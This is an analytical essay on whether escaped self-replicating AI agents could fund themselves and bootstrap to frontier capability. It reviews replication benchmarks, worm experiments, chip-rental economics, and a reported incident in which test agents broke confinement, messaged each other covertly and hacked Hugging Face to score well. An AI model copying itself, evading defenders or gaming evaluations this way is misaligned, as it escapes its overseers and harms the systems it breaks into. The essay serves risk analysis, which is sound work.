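# Whether weak self-replicating AI agents could bootstrap themselves to frontier-level capability

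## The argument and the quantities it depends on

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work towards a goal over many steps. A self-replicating agent can also set up a working copy of itself on another computer. Since 2023, researchers have asked what would happen if such agents escaped onto the internet and paid for their own machines. They might be only a nuisance, much like a computer virus. More alarmingly, they might bootstrap, using their existing abilities to train or steal a much stronger model.

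Each agent runs on one or a few data-centre chips and is much less capable than a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Any power the agents have comes from their numbers, so the argument is about the population: all the running copies, with the money and machines they control. Whether such a population could reach the frontier depends on several separate conditions, most of which involve quantities that people can at least estimate.

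### A yardstick from 2023

The idea of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and formerly went by the name ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could do four things on its own:

- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
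- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install itself on new systems and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

METR deliberately set a standard that a system could meet without being able to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer. It wanted the threshold to remain meaningful even if someone else had already leaked them. That choice has proved useful because anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one doesn't need to steal them.

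Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on twelve tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system. Among the hardest were a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target, and further training a small model on rented machines. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), so failing most of them would be strong evidence that an agent was incapable of ARA, but passing them would be much weaker evidence that it was capable. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the phishing attack, a GPT-4 agent researched a stranger with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues judged the agents "far from capable of ARA", but did not rule out that the next generation of models would be capable. When a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote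 the refusal so that the run could continue, because the experiment measured ability rather than willingness.

ARA began as a capability measure, a set of skills that a laboratory could test for. The paper also describes a scenario in which thousands or millions of copies run for years, and says they might "possibly train more advanced successors". None of its twelve tasks tested this kind of bootstrapping. Later writers used ARA more as a name for the scenario than as a measure. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) treats ARA as a "threat model" in which copying is the essential step towards a fleet of agents out of control. The same paper quotes Anthropic's version, which is closer to the original and measures whether a model makes "meaningful progress" towards gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people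 and surviving unaided. The two uses need different evidence. A good score on a skills test is strong evidence that a system can do certain things over a few hours, but fairly weak evidence that a population of such systems would grow while people were trying to get rid of it.

### From a rented chip to a frontier model

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, gave the clearest early statement of the threat in 2024. Suppose a chip rents for $1 an hour. Can an agent running on that chip earn $1 an hour, continuously, with no human help? If it can, Segerie argued, copying turns into something like an exponential process. It would probably level off, but what remained would resemble an endemic virus, very hard to shut down. (Strictly speaking, a dollar an hour only keeps the agent alive. Growth needs a surplus, and a model too big for one chip has to cover the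 rent on several.)

Segerie did not expect the first such agents to kill anyone, but worried that selection would make later generations more competent and more inclined to preserve themselves, because copies that earn more, hide better and resist shutdown leave more copies behind. Segerie put the chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of control at 60% once agents could adapt fully. Sceptics replied that escaped agents would have to match the laboratories' progress with far fewer chips.

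Selection by itself does not get anyone to a frontier model, though. Copies of the same weights running the same software are identical, and selection has nothing to work on until somebody changes one or the other. Small changes to a small model also leave it a small model. To get from Segerie's self-supporting agent to the frontier takes a longer chain:

1. The agents persist.
2. They earn more than they cost.
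3. They turn the surplus into chips.
4. They use the chips to improve themselves.
5. They train a frontier model, or steal one.

Persistence requires copies to appear at least as fast as people remove them. Segerie correctly pointed out that a population only has to survive in one place to spread again, but a dormant copy on somebody's laptop earns no money and trains no models. The later steps need copies that keep running on expensive hardware owned by a company that could notice them. Replication tests bear most directly on persistence. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks replication into component abilities, which include extracting the model's own weights, deploying to new systems and obtaining money or computing power. METR left out weight extraction, which an open-weight agent can skip.

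The agents need a steady income from customers or victims. That income has to cover rent as well as frozen accounts, failed jobs and machines lost to clean-up. An agent in hiding that sells honest work also competes with lawful services that run similar models and spend nothing on hiding.

The agents must then use the money to rent chips. Renting one chip is an ordinary purchase, but renting ten thousand in one building means negotiating with one of a small number of companies, which will want to know who the customer is. The argument therefore also requires either that the agents can find people or front companies to do the buying, or that many small, scattered purchases can substitute for one large cluster.

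Self-improvement covers several methods that differ widely in cost. The agents might write better software around the model. They might fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks) or use distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a stronger model. The argument assumes that the cheap methods will keep producing gains, but they could just as well produce one quick gain and then little more. The agents must also be able to tell whether a modified copy is better. This is easy when they are measuring performance on a coding test, but hard for a trait like staying solvent for six months.

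The last step is to train a frontier-level model or steal one, and the two routes have mostly different requirements. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, plus data and know-how. Theft requires breaking into a company that expects such attacks, then finding enough hardware to run the stolen model, which is far less than was needed to train it. On either route, the agents must also be willing to create or run a stronger system whose goals may differ from their own.

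The overall probability of success is not simply the product of the probabilities of each step, which would be about 17% for five steps at 70% each. The steps are not independent, since the skills that help an agent stay hidden also help it earn money. Some steps can also be bypassed. Theft avoids most of the need for chips, and a rich human backer could supply both money and hardware. Whenever a laboratory publishes better open weights, the whole population can upgrade by downloading them. The product covers only the longest route, so each shortcut needs its own estimate.

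### Weights, training and computing power

How hard the steps are depends on a few quantities. GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, two small, old models that METR's 2023 tasks used, illustrate these quantities well enough.

GPT-J has 6 billion weights, which take up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. A gigabit internet connection can transfer that in under two minutes. For a self-replicatingq agent, finding a machine to run the model on is harder than copying the file.

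Running a trained model is called inference. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, that the model processes. For GPT-J, this is about 12 billion FLOP per token. An agent needs inference for as long as it runs, so Segerie's dollar an hour is a continuing expense.

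Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. As a rule of thumb, it takes six FLOP per weight per token. Meta trained LLaMA-7B, which has roughly 7 billion weights, on about a trillion tokens, so its pretraining took around 4 × 10²² FLOP.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape a model's skills and behaviour. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 100 million tokens, for example, would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of its pretraining compute. This gap explains why self-improvement looks so much easier than training from scratch. It does not hold for every kind of post-training, because a model that learns by repeatedly attempting long tasks also needs compute for all the attempts.

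Analysts convert FLOP into hardware using H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, divides a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP per second (just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). Google's TPUv7 chip is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the limit. For inference, the speed at which a chip can move data often matters more.

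At its theoretical peak speed, one H100 would take about eight months to pretrain LLaMA-7B and about 35 minutes to do the fine-tuning run. At Segerie's figure of a dollar an hour, the pretraining would cost roughly $5,900. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so the actual cost would be several times higher. A small criminal business could still afford it, but the resulting model would be of little use to anyone in 2026.

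A population with a thousand H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year on the same generous assumption. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so a thousand H100s would be less than one part in 15,000 of the total. Developers use some of the rest for research and for serving customers rather than for training, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Even so, a thousand chips is very few for an AI laboratory, though it would be a lot for a population of agents in hiding.

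### Today's frontier or the moving one

People who disagree about bootstrapping often have two different claims in mind. Suppose F(t) is the laboratories' capability level at time t and P(t) is the population's, with t = 0 as the present. The absolute claim is that the population eventually reaches today's frontier level, F(0). The relative claim is that it matches the laboratories at the time, so that P(t) reaches F(t). If the laboratories' level does not fall, the relative claim implies the absolute one, but not the reverse.

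In a hypothetical case, the population starts with a thousandth of the laboratories' training computation and doubles it every year, while the laboratories triple theirs. After ten years, the population has slightly more computation than the laboratories started with, but the laboratories' lead has grown from a factor of 1,000 to nearly 58,000.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of computation yields. If better methods double it every year and everyone learns of them, the population reaches the old frontier in five years instead of ten. The gap in any given year is the same as it would have been without the new methods, because the laboratories have them too. Published research, cheaper chips and new open-weight models likewise make the absolute claim easier to satisfy but do little for the relative one. To close the relative gap, the population has to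 grow faster than the laboratories or take their work.

Which claim matters depends on the harm. Kinniment and colleagues worried, among other things, that runaway copies might improve their ability to design bioweapons. A system that can do that is still dangerous if a better one exists elsewhere, although defenders with the better one may reduce the danger. The absolute claim is enough for that sort of harm, and the date when the copies reach that capability matters a great deal. To outcompete or overpower the laboratories and everything they deploy, a population of copies would have to come close to satisfying the relative claim or have some advantage other than capability.

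### Breaking in, breaking out and getting away

In 2026 AI agents began to make news by hacking companies, and reports grouped together events that matter to the chain in different ways. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to systems, by technical means or by trickery, and human criminals have done it for decades. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which a developer has confined a model. By Sourbut's account both had happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. The escape that matters for bootstrapping is one that leaves a model running on machines its developer does not control. Infiltration instead suggests an AI system that stays inside an organisation and works against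 it from a position of trust.

One incident included both types that had occurred. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set the models a hacking challenge in pre-release testing. Lawrence Chan, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here's why it matters*, describes how they broke out of the test environment, gained further access inside OpenAI's systems and then compromised Hugging Face's live infrastructure to do well on the test. More cases came to light in August, including attempts by models under test to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* also reported that OpenAI had detected another case of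 its models hacking companies.

This is good evidence that the best models can get through real defences, which matters for the theft of weights. It gives little evidence that weak agents could support themselves this way, because the attackers were frontier models and OpenAI was paying for their chips. The clean-up also gives some idea of what a persistent population of agents would face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes revoked credentials, stricter controls on what may run on its clusters, alerts that reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, and a report to the police.

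## Copying and persisting, as tested so far

The first step in the chain is persistence, which requires agents to make working copies of themselves. To do this, an agent has to get control of a machine with enough memory, transfer the weights, install the software that runs them and start a new agent on top. METR's 2023 agents were far from able to do this. By May 2026, a model that runs on a single data-centre chip had completed all these steps three times in a row, on machines that researchers had made easy to break into.

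### Where copying breaks down

AISI first tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up copies on new hardware, and staying on that hardware for long periods. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring was generous because it measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would score above 50%.

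The models could start up machines at cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and extract model weights protected by simple security. They struggled with "know your customer" checks, which verify a new customer's identity, and with setting up agents robustly enough to last. Models' overall success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI figures quoted in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

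A model can pass separate tests of each step and still fail to complete the steps in sequence. Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research therefore tested the whole sequence. They put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another, then told the agent to break in and copy a model and its software to the second machine. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows some of their results, excluding runs in which the model refused.

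| Agent | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. These models copied themselves, but the Claude agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. This tests the same skills but isn't self-replication.

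Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but nearly always failed to get the copied model running. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 nine months later, and almost all of the improvement came in this second stage, which is fiddly systems administration. The Qwen models failed some runs at both stages.

Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, with both succeeding 33% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because GPT-5.4 had to install the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. The samples are also small. With 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

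### The hardware one copy needs

Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which Air and colleagues say rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. Segerie's estimate of a dollar an hour was therefore about right for the smaller model, if a bit low. Running one copy of that model for a year costs roughly $9,000 to $18,000 in rent.

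Models may be able to replicate on cheaper hardware. If compressed to half a byte per weight, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B would take up less than 14 gigabytes, which would fit on a good gaming card, though compression somewhat reduces the model's quality. Air and colleagues expect models of this size to replicate on consumer cards, but they ran their tests on data-centre chips.

Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), studied much cheaper hardware, household devices, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens a second, at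 which a 500-word page takes nearly half an hour. The researchers estimate that two million such devices, about as many as one real network of hijacked gadgets reached, would together match some 40 H100s. A population of agents could therefore run undetected in a great many homes and still have very little computing power.

### Copies of copies

A population also needs copies that can copy themselves. Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt, and left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. Its copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

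This shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. If each step worked a third of the time, as in the single-step runs, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries.

A population of agents can tolerate many failures, however, because another copy can always try again. The best evidence comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto. The team built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help, and used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU to control it. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices.

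Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. Most failures came from badly formed code rather than a wrong choice of attack. Yet by the end of the week the worm had gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

"Copy" has a weaker meaning here than in the Palisade tests. Most of the 33 machines had no suitable chip, so the copies on them contained only the agent program, which sent its questions to a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, that model ran on a pool of chips the researchers supplied. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could install the model on a machine with a suitable chip, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm also relied on purpose-built copying tools, which the researchers had added because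 the model kept making mistakes when it attempted the installation without them.

The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, rather than exponentially, and then slowed as the easier targets ran out. A network of 33 machines is too small to show how such a worm would spread across the internet, but the result does not support the idea that copying automatically leads to explosive growth.

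The worm did adapt, which matters for persistence because a conventional worm dies out once people patch the flaws it was built to use. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm used published information about those flaws to take control in 41 of 67 attempts. It also sometimes rewrote its own code when local security controls interfered.

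Zhou and Freeman found that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The population can therefore get better at copying while its weights stay the same. This is a modest exception to the point that selection can't act on identical copies.

In another of their experiments, an agent had to spread through eight cloud computers made to look like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It installed an 8-billion-weight model on them, so this too was a stronger model setting up a weaker one. Models of 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the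 end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

### Soft targets and agents under orders

All of these experiments made things easy for the agent. Guan and colleagues planted at least one exploitable flaw in every machine and ran no antivirus, active firewall or intrusion detection. Each of Palisade's web applications had one simple flaw and stored login details where a successful intruder would find them. Palisade's prompt also named the machine to attack, whereas an agent on the real internet would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips.

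Anthropic's network required no password. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but the experiment still tests a narrower question: whether an agent already inside a machine can set up a working model there. In October 2026, small models could often do this, but not reliably as part of a longer job.

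The agents were also following instructions. Palisade's and Anthropic's prompts told them to replicate, and the Toronto worm was built solely to do so. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. Some models refused even when told to replicate. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target. But refusals offer little protection against someone who wants to release a worm, because fine-tuning can remove them from an open-weight model.

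Air and colleagues argue that agents could copy themselves faster than defenders could catch them, since each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions of every kind, many of them by people trying hard to avoid detection. A stolen chip running a language model all day is much easier to notice, although in a company that does machine learning it may look like ordinary work.

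The Toronto team deliberately left out anything that would help its worm hide, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It adds that familiar measures still cut off the worm's routes: dividing up networks, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching.

### The Hugging Face incident

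The closest thing to a test against real defences happened by accident, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

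No AI agent is known to have escaped with its weights or supported itself outside its developer's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents running code on Hugging Face's machines and taking credentials and private data, but the models doing this were still running as OpenAI's own workloads, so they were easy to shut down once someone decided to do it. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI reported shutting down the main model's whole family by 23 July, then found one more version and stopped it on 29 July.

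The slow response is more worrying. A monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, yet by 8 July agents had found a new way to message each other. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. An incomplete clean-up can evidently let later agents regain access even after all the original agents have stopped running. In this case, however, OpenAI itself kept launching the new agents.

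In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, expected frontier agents to be capable within six months (by February 2027) of keeping a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. Such agents would not need to pay for chips, because the company would unknowingly supply them. The forecast concerns the strongest models, so it provides little evidence about what weaker agents could do on rented or stolen machines.

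### Surviving for months

The longest replication experiment lasted seven days, and nobody tried to remove the agents. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double every few days. If it doubles every three days without interference, defenders would have to remove copies within an average of roughly 4.3 days to make the population shrink.

That is harder than a median detection time of 10 days suggests, because defenders speed up once they know what to look for, and a single patch or blocked address can remove many copies at once. Palisade's agents set up each copy a little differently, which makes it harder to write one rule that catches them all.

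How long a copy lasts and how much it can do depend on the hardware it runs on. Few people inspect a cheap television box, so a copy there might last for years, but it would be too slow to do much. A data-centre chip is fast enough for useful work, but a copy there is more likely to be noticed by the chip's owner. An agent that rents such a chip openly doesn't have to break in, but it has to earn the rent, pass identity checks and keep itself running. The last two were the hardest tasks for the models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025. No one has yet shown a modest agent doing all this for months while a security team tries to shut it down.

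## Earning money and the arithmetic of growth

Agents that earn more than their rent can spend the surplus on more chips. The population's growth rate then depends mostly on the size of the surplus and on whether the agents rent or buy the chips.

### Renting and buying

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, the agent on it earns $3 an hour, and the provider wants each week's rent in advance. The chip costs $336 a week and brings in $504. At the end of the week, the agents can spend the whole $504 on the next week's rent, which pays for one and a half chips. So the population grows by 50% a week and doubles in about 12 days.

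More generally, if each chip earns *r* an hour and costs *c*, and rent is due every *T* days, the doubling time is *T* × ln 2 / ln(*r*/*c*). If rent is due four weeks ahead, the same agents take 48 days to double. Many cloud companies bill by the hour, for which the formula gives an absurd doubling time of under two hours. With billing that frequent, growth is limited instead by how long an agent takes to set up a machine, find a customer, finish the job and get paid. Even a week is optimistic for most honest work.

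Buying chips is far slower, because the agents have to save up the full price of a chip before they can add one. An installed chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server. A chip that earns a surplus of $1 an hour makes $8,760 a year, so it would need almost six years to pay for another. The new chips earn money too, so the population doubles in about four years. With a surplus of $5 an hour, it doubles in under ten months.

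These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, since an owner pays no rent. If power and space cost 50 cents an hour, an agent earning $3 an hour would keep $2.50, and a population of owners would double in about 19 months. That is still nearly 50 times as long as renters with the same income would take.

Training a frontier model from scratch in a few months might take about 29,000 H100s. Growing to that number from a single eight-chip server takes about 12 doublings.

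| How the agents get chips | Hourly earnings per chip | Doubling time | From 8 chips to 29,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at $2 an hour, paid weekly | $3 income | 12 days | 20 weeks |
| Rent at $2 an hour, paid weekly | $2.20 income | 51 days | 20 months |
| Buy at $50,000 | $1 surplus | 4 years | 47 years |
| Buy at $50,000 | $5 surplus | 9.5 months | 9 years |

Twenty weeks is alarmingly short, but the estimate assumes that the last chip earns as much as the first. Eight chips at $3 an hour bring in about $210,000 a year, which a small business could earn. At the same rate, 29,000 chips bring in about $760 million. In the last 12 days, the agents would have to find as much new work as in all the previous months, and they would presumably have taken the best-paid jobs first. If income per chip fell by 3.4% with each doubling, it would drop below the $2 hourly rent before the agents reached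 29,000 chips.

Losses slow growth in the same way. If the agents lose 10% of their chips every week to clean-ups and closed accounts, the doubling time rises from 12 days to 16. If they lose a third every week, growth stops. Renters lose at most a week's rent each time, while an owner loses $50,000 if the police seize a chip.

### What chips cost in late 2026

An estimate of $2 an hour is now too low for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, and Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52. Advertised prices tend to be higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A customer with no track record probably pays closer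 to the advertised rate.

At the November price of $2.95 an hour, agents earning $3 an hour would take more than nine months to double in number, instead of 12 days. To keep multiplying by 1.5 each week at that price, they would need to earn about $4.43 an hour. At $3.53, agents earning $3 an hour would shrink in number by 15% a week.

Older chips are cheaper. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, gives a November median price of $1.94 for the A100, which can run the 27-billion-weight model that copied itself in Palisade's tests. The $2 case is therefore still realistic, though with a slower chip. The A100 has about a third of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, so matching 29,000 H100s would take roughly 92,000 A100s.

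The purchase price of $50,000 is about right for new equipment. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*, a guide from a company that sells computing power, lists an eight-chip H100 system at $400,000 or more, which is at least $50,000 a chip. Used chips can cost far less. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a single listing of 9,600 second-hand A100s, or $6,250 a chip. At that price, a surplus of $1 an hour would double the population in about six months, but the agents would first need $60 million and a building with enough power.

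Owning the newest chips can be even more profitable. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that cloud companies earn back the cost of a B200 in about nine months. An owner who reinvested all of those earnings could double their stock of chips in a little over six months. But anyone with the capital and a data centre can earn this return, so it gives AI agents no special advantage. It also may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Lower rental prices would help agents that rent chips, unless the price of their work fell as well.

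### When an agent can support itself

Rent is only one of an agent's costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Failed attempts could be a large cost for an unreliable agent, which pays for the computation whether or not the customer accepts the work.

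Breaking even does not make an agent hard to stop. As Qu and colleagues point out, an agent with plenty of money still depends on its host, and one company can switch it off. Qu and colleagues reserve the term "fully self-sovereign" for self-funding agents that can also copy themselves faster than others remove them, and revise their own strategies and code as conditions change. They argue that the necessary parts already exist, including cryptocurrency wallets that don't require a verified identity, and services that accept cryptocurrency for model access and servers. (Many cloud companies do check who their customers are.)

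An agent can also go broke while making a profit on average. Suppose it averages $3 an hour by finishing one job worth about $2,000 every four weeks. If rent is due weekly, it has to pay for several weeks before any money arrives, so it needs a reserve or a way to share risk with other agents. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet that could spread this risk, but whoever controls the wallet could cut off every agent that relies on it. Separate wallets avoid that weakness, but each agent then has to cover its own shortfalls.

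In a third arrangement, each agent keeps its own wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer, because people have a reason to build them. These payments would slow growth. If the developer took half the surplus in the $2 rental example, the population would double in about 22 days instead of 12.

### What agents have earned so far

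The most systematic evidence comes from simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, an AI model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the second version adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs has also made models compete with one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

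Spread over a year, that is about $1.28 an hour, less than the rent on an A100. This comparison slightly understates what an agent could earn per chip, because running one vending machine doesn't keep a chip busy all year, and the same chip could manage several. But the models in this contest are much stronger than any that fit on one chip.

Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. In a 2025 trial described by Futurism, one AI agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin, having ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Simulations show that models have improved a great deal since, but simulated customers can't try every trick that real ones can.

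Qu and colleagues cite one case of an agent making real money online. It published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is roughly ten cents a post, or $1.19 an hour before costs. This income would be hard to multiply, since a hundred such agents would be competing for the same readers and advertisers.

Freelance work pays better, but the agent has to satisfy a client. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues quote a 2025 success rate of 2.5%. At that rate, an agent would have to attempt 40 projects for each one it got paid for, and would probably lose its platform account long before it had attempted that many.

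That score almost certainly understates what agents can do now. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a piece of software in 14 hours for $251 in a programming test from Epoch AI and METR. The testers estimated that the job would take a person two to 17 weeks. Work like that could be worth many times its cost. But few clients would pay full price for a copy of a program that already exists, and the test did not require the model to find a client, agree on a price or collect the money.

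Qu and colleagues note that researchers lack a good benchmark that measures revenue and operating costs together. Until one exists, a 50% margin on rented chips is an assumption. Both hourly figures above are below the cheapest rent that would keep a capable agent running all the time, though neither trial was designed to maximize income per chip.

### Competition for the same work

Even if agents become good enough to earn a surplus, competition may remove it. A modestly capable agent doing lawful work has little to sell that a company couldn't also sell. A company can run the same model or a stronger one, keep its chips busy around the clock, sign contracts and build a reputation. If $2 of chip time brought in $3, companies would rent thousands of chips to do the same work, until the price of the work fell or chip rents rose enough to remove the surplus.

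Agents in hiding would then be worse off than the companies. If competition pushed the income from a chip down to its cost of $2 an hour, an agent that lost a tenth of its income to frozen accounts and abandoned jobs would earn only $1.80. A population of such agents would halve in under seven weeks.

The market for running open-weight models already looks like this. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that tracks chip prices, reports that 18 to 22 providers were offering the same popular open models on one marketplace in September 2026. It also reports that running one of these models on a rented H100 cost $0.27 per million output tokens when the chip was fully busy and $0.64 under a more realistic load. A lone agent waiting for its next job can't fill the idle time with other customers' requests, as a large provider can.

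Sellers of AI work faced higher costs and lower prices in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents had risen, while token prices had plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power.

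Better AI could make this worse for weaker agents by raising the rent on chips. In *Import AI 467*, Clark summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if a single H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. That is about $28 an hour, some 15 times the spot price Patel was using. Most of the gain would go to whoever owned the chips. A weaker agent that could earn only $3 an hour on the same hardware would be outbid by someone with a better model.

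I would expect this objection to hold for most lawful work over a year or more, but markets take time to adjust.

A new model might open a profitable niche for a couple of months before companies enter it. If the agents' chip count grew by a factor of 1.5 each week, eight chips would become about 205 in eight weeks. The agents also pay no wages and probably no tax, and they can keep operating at zero profit, whereas investors would close a company that did the same. Agents on hijacked machines pay no rent either, but they can work only until the owner notices.

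### Crime as a source of income

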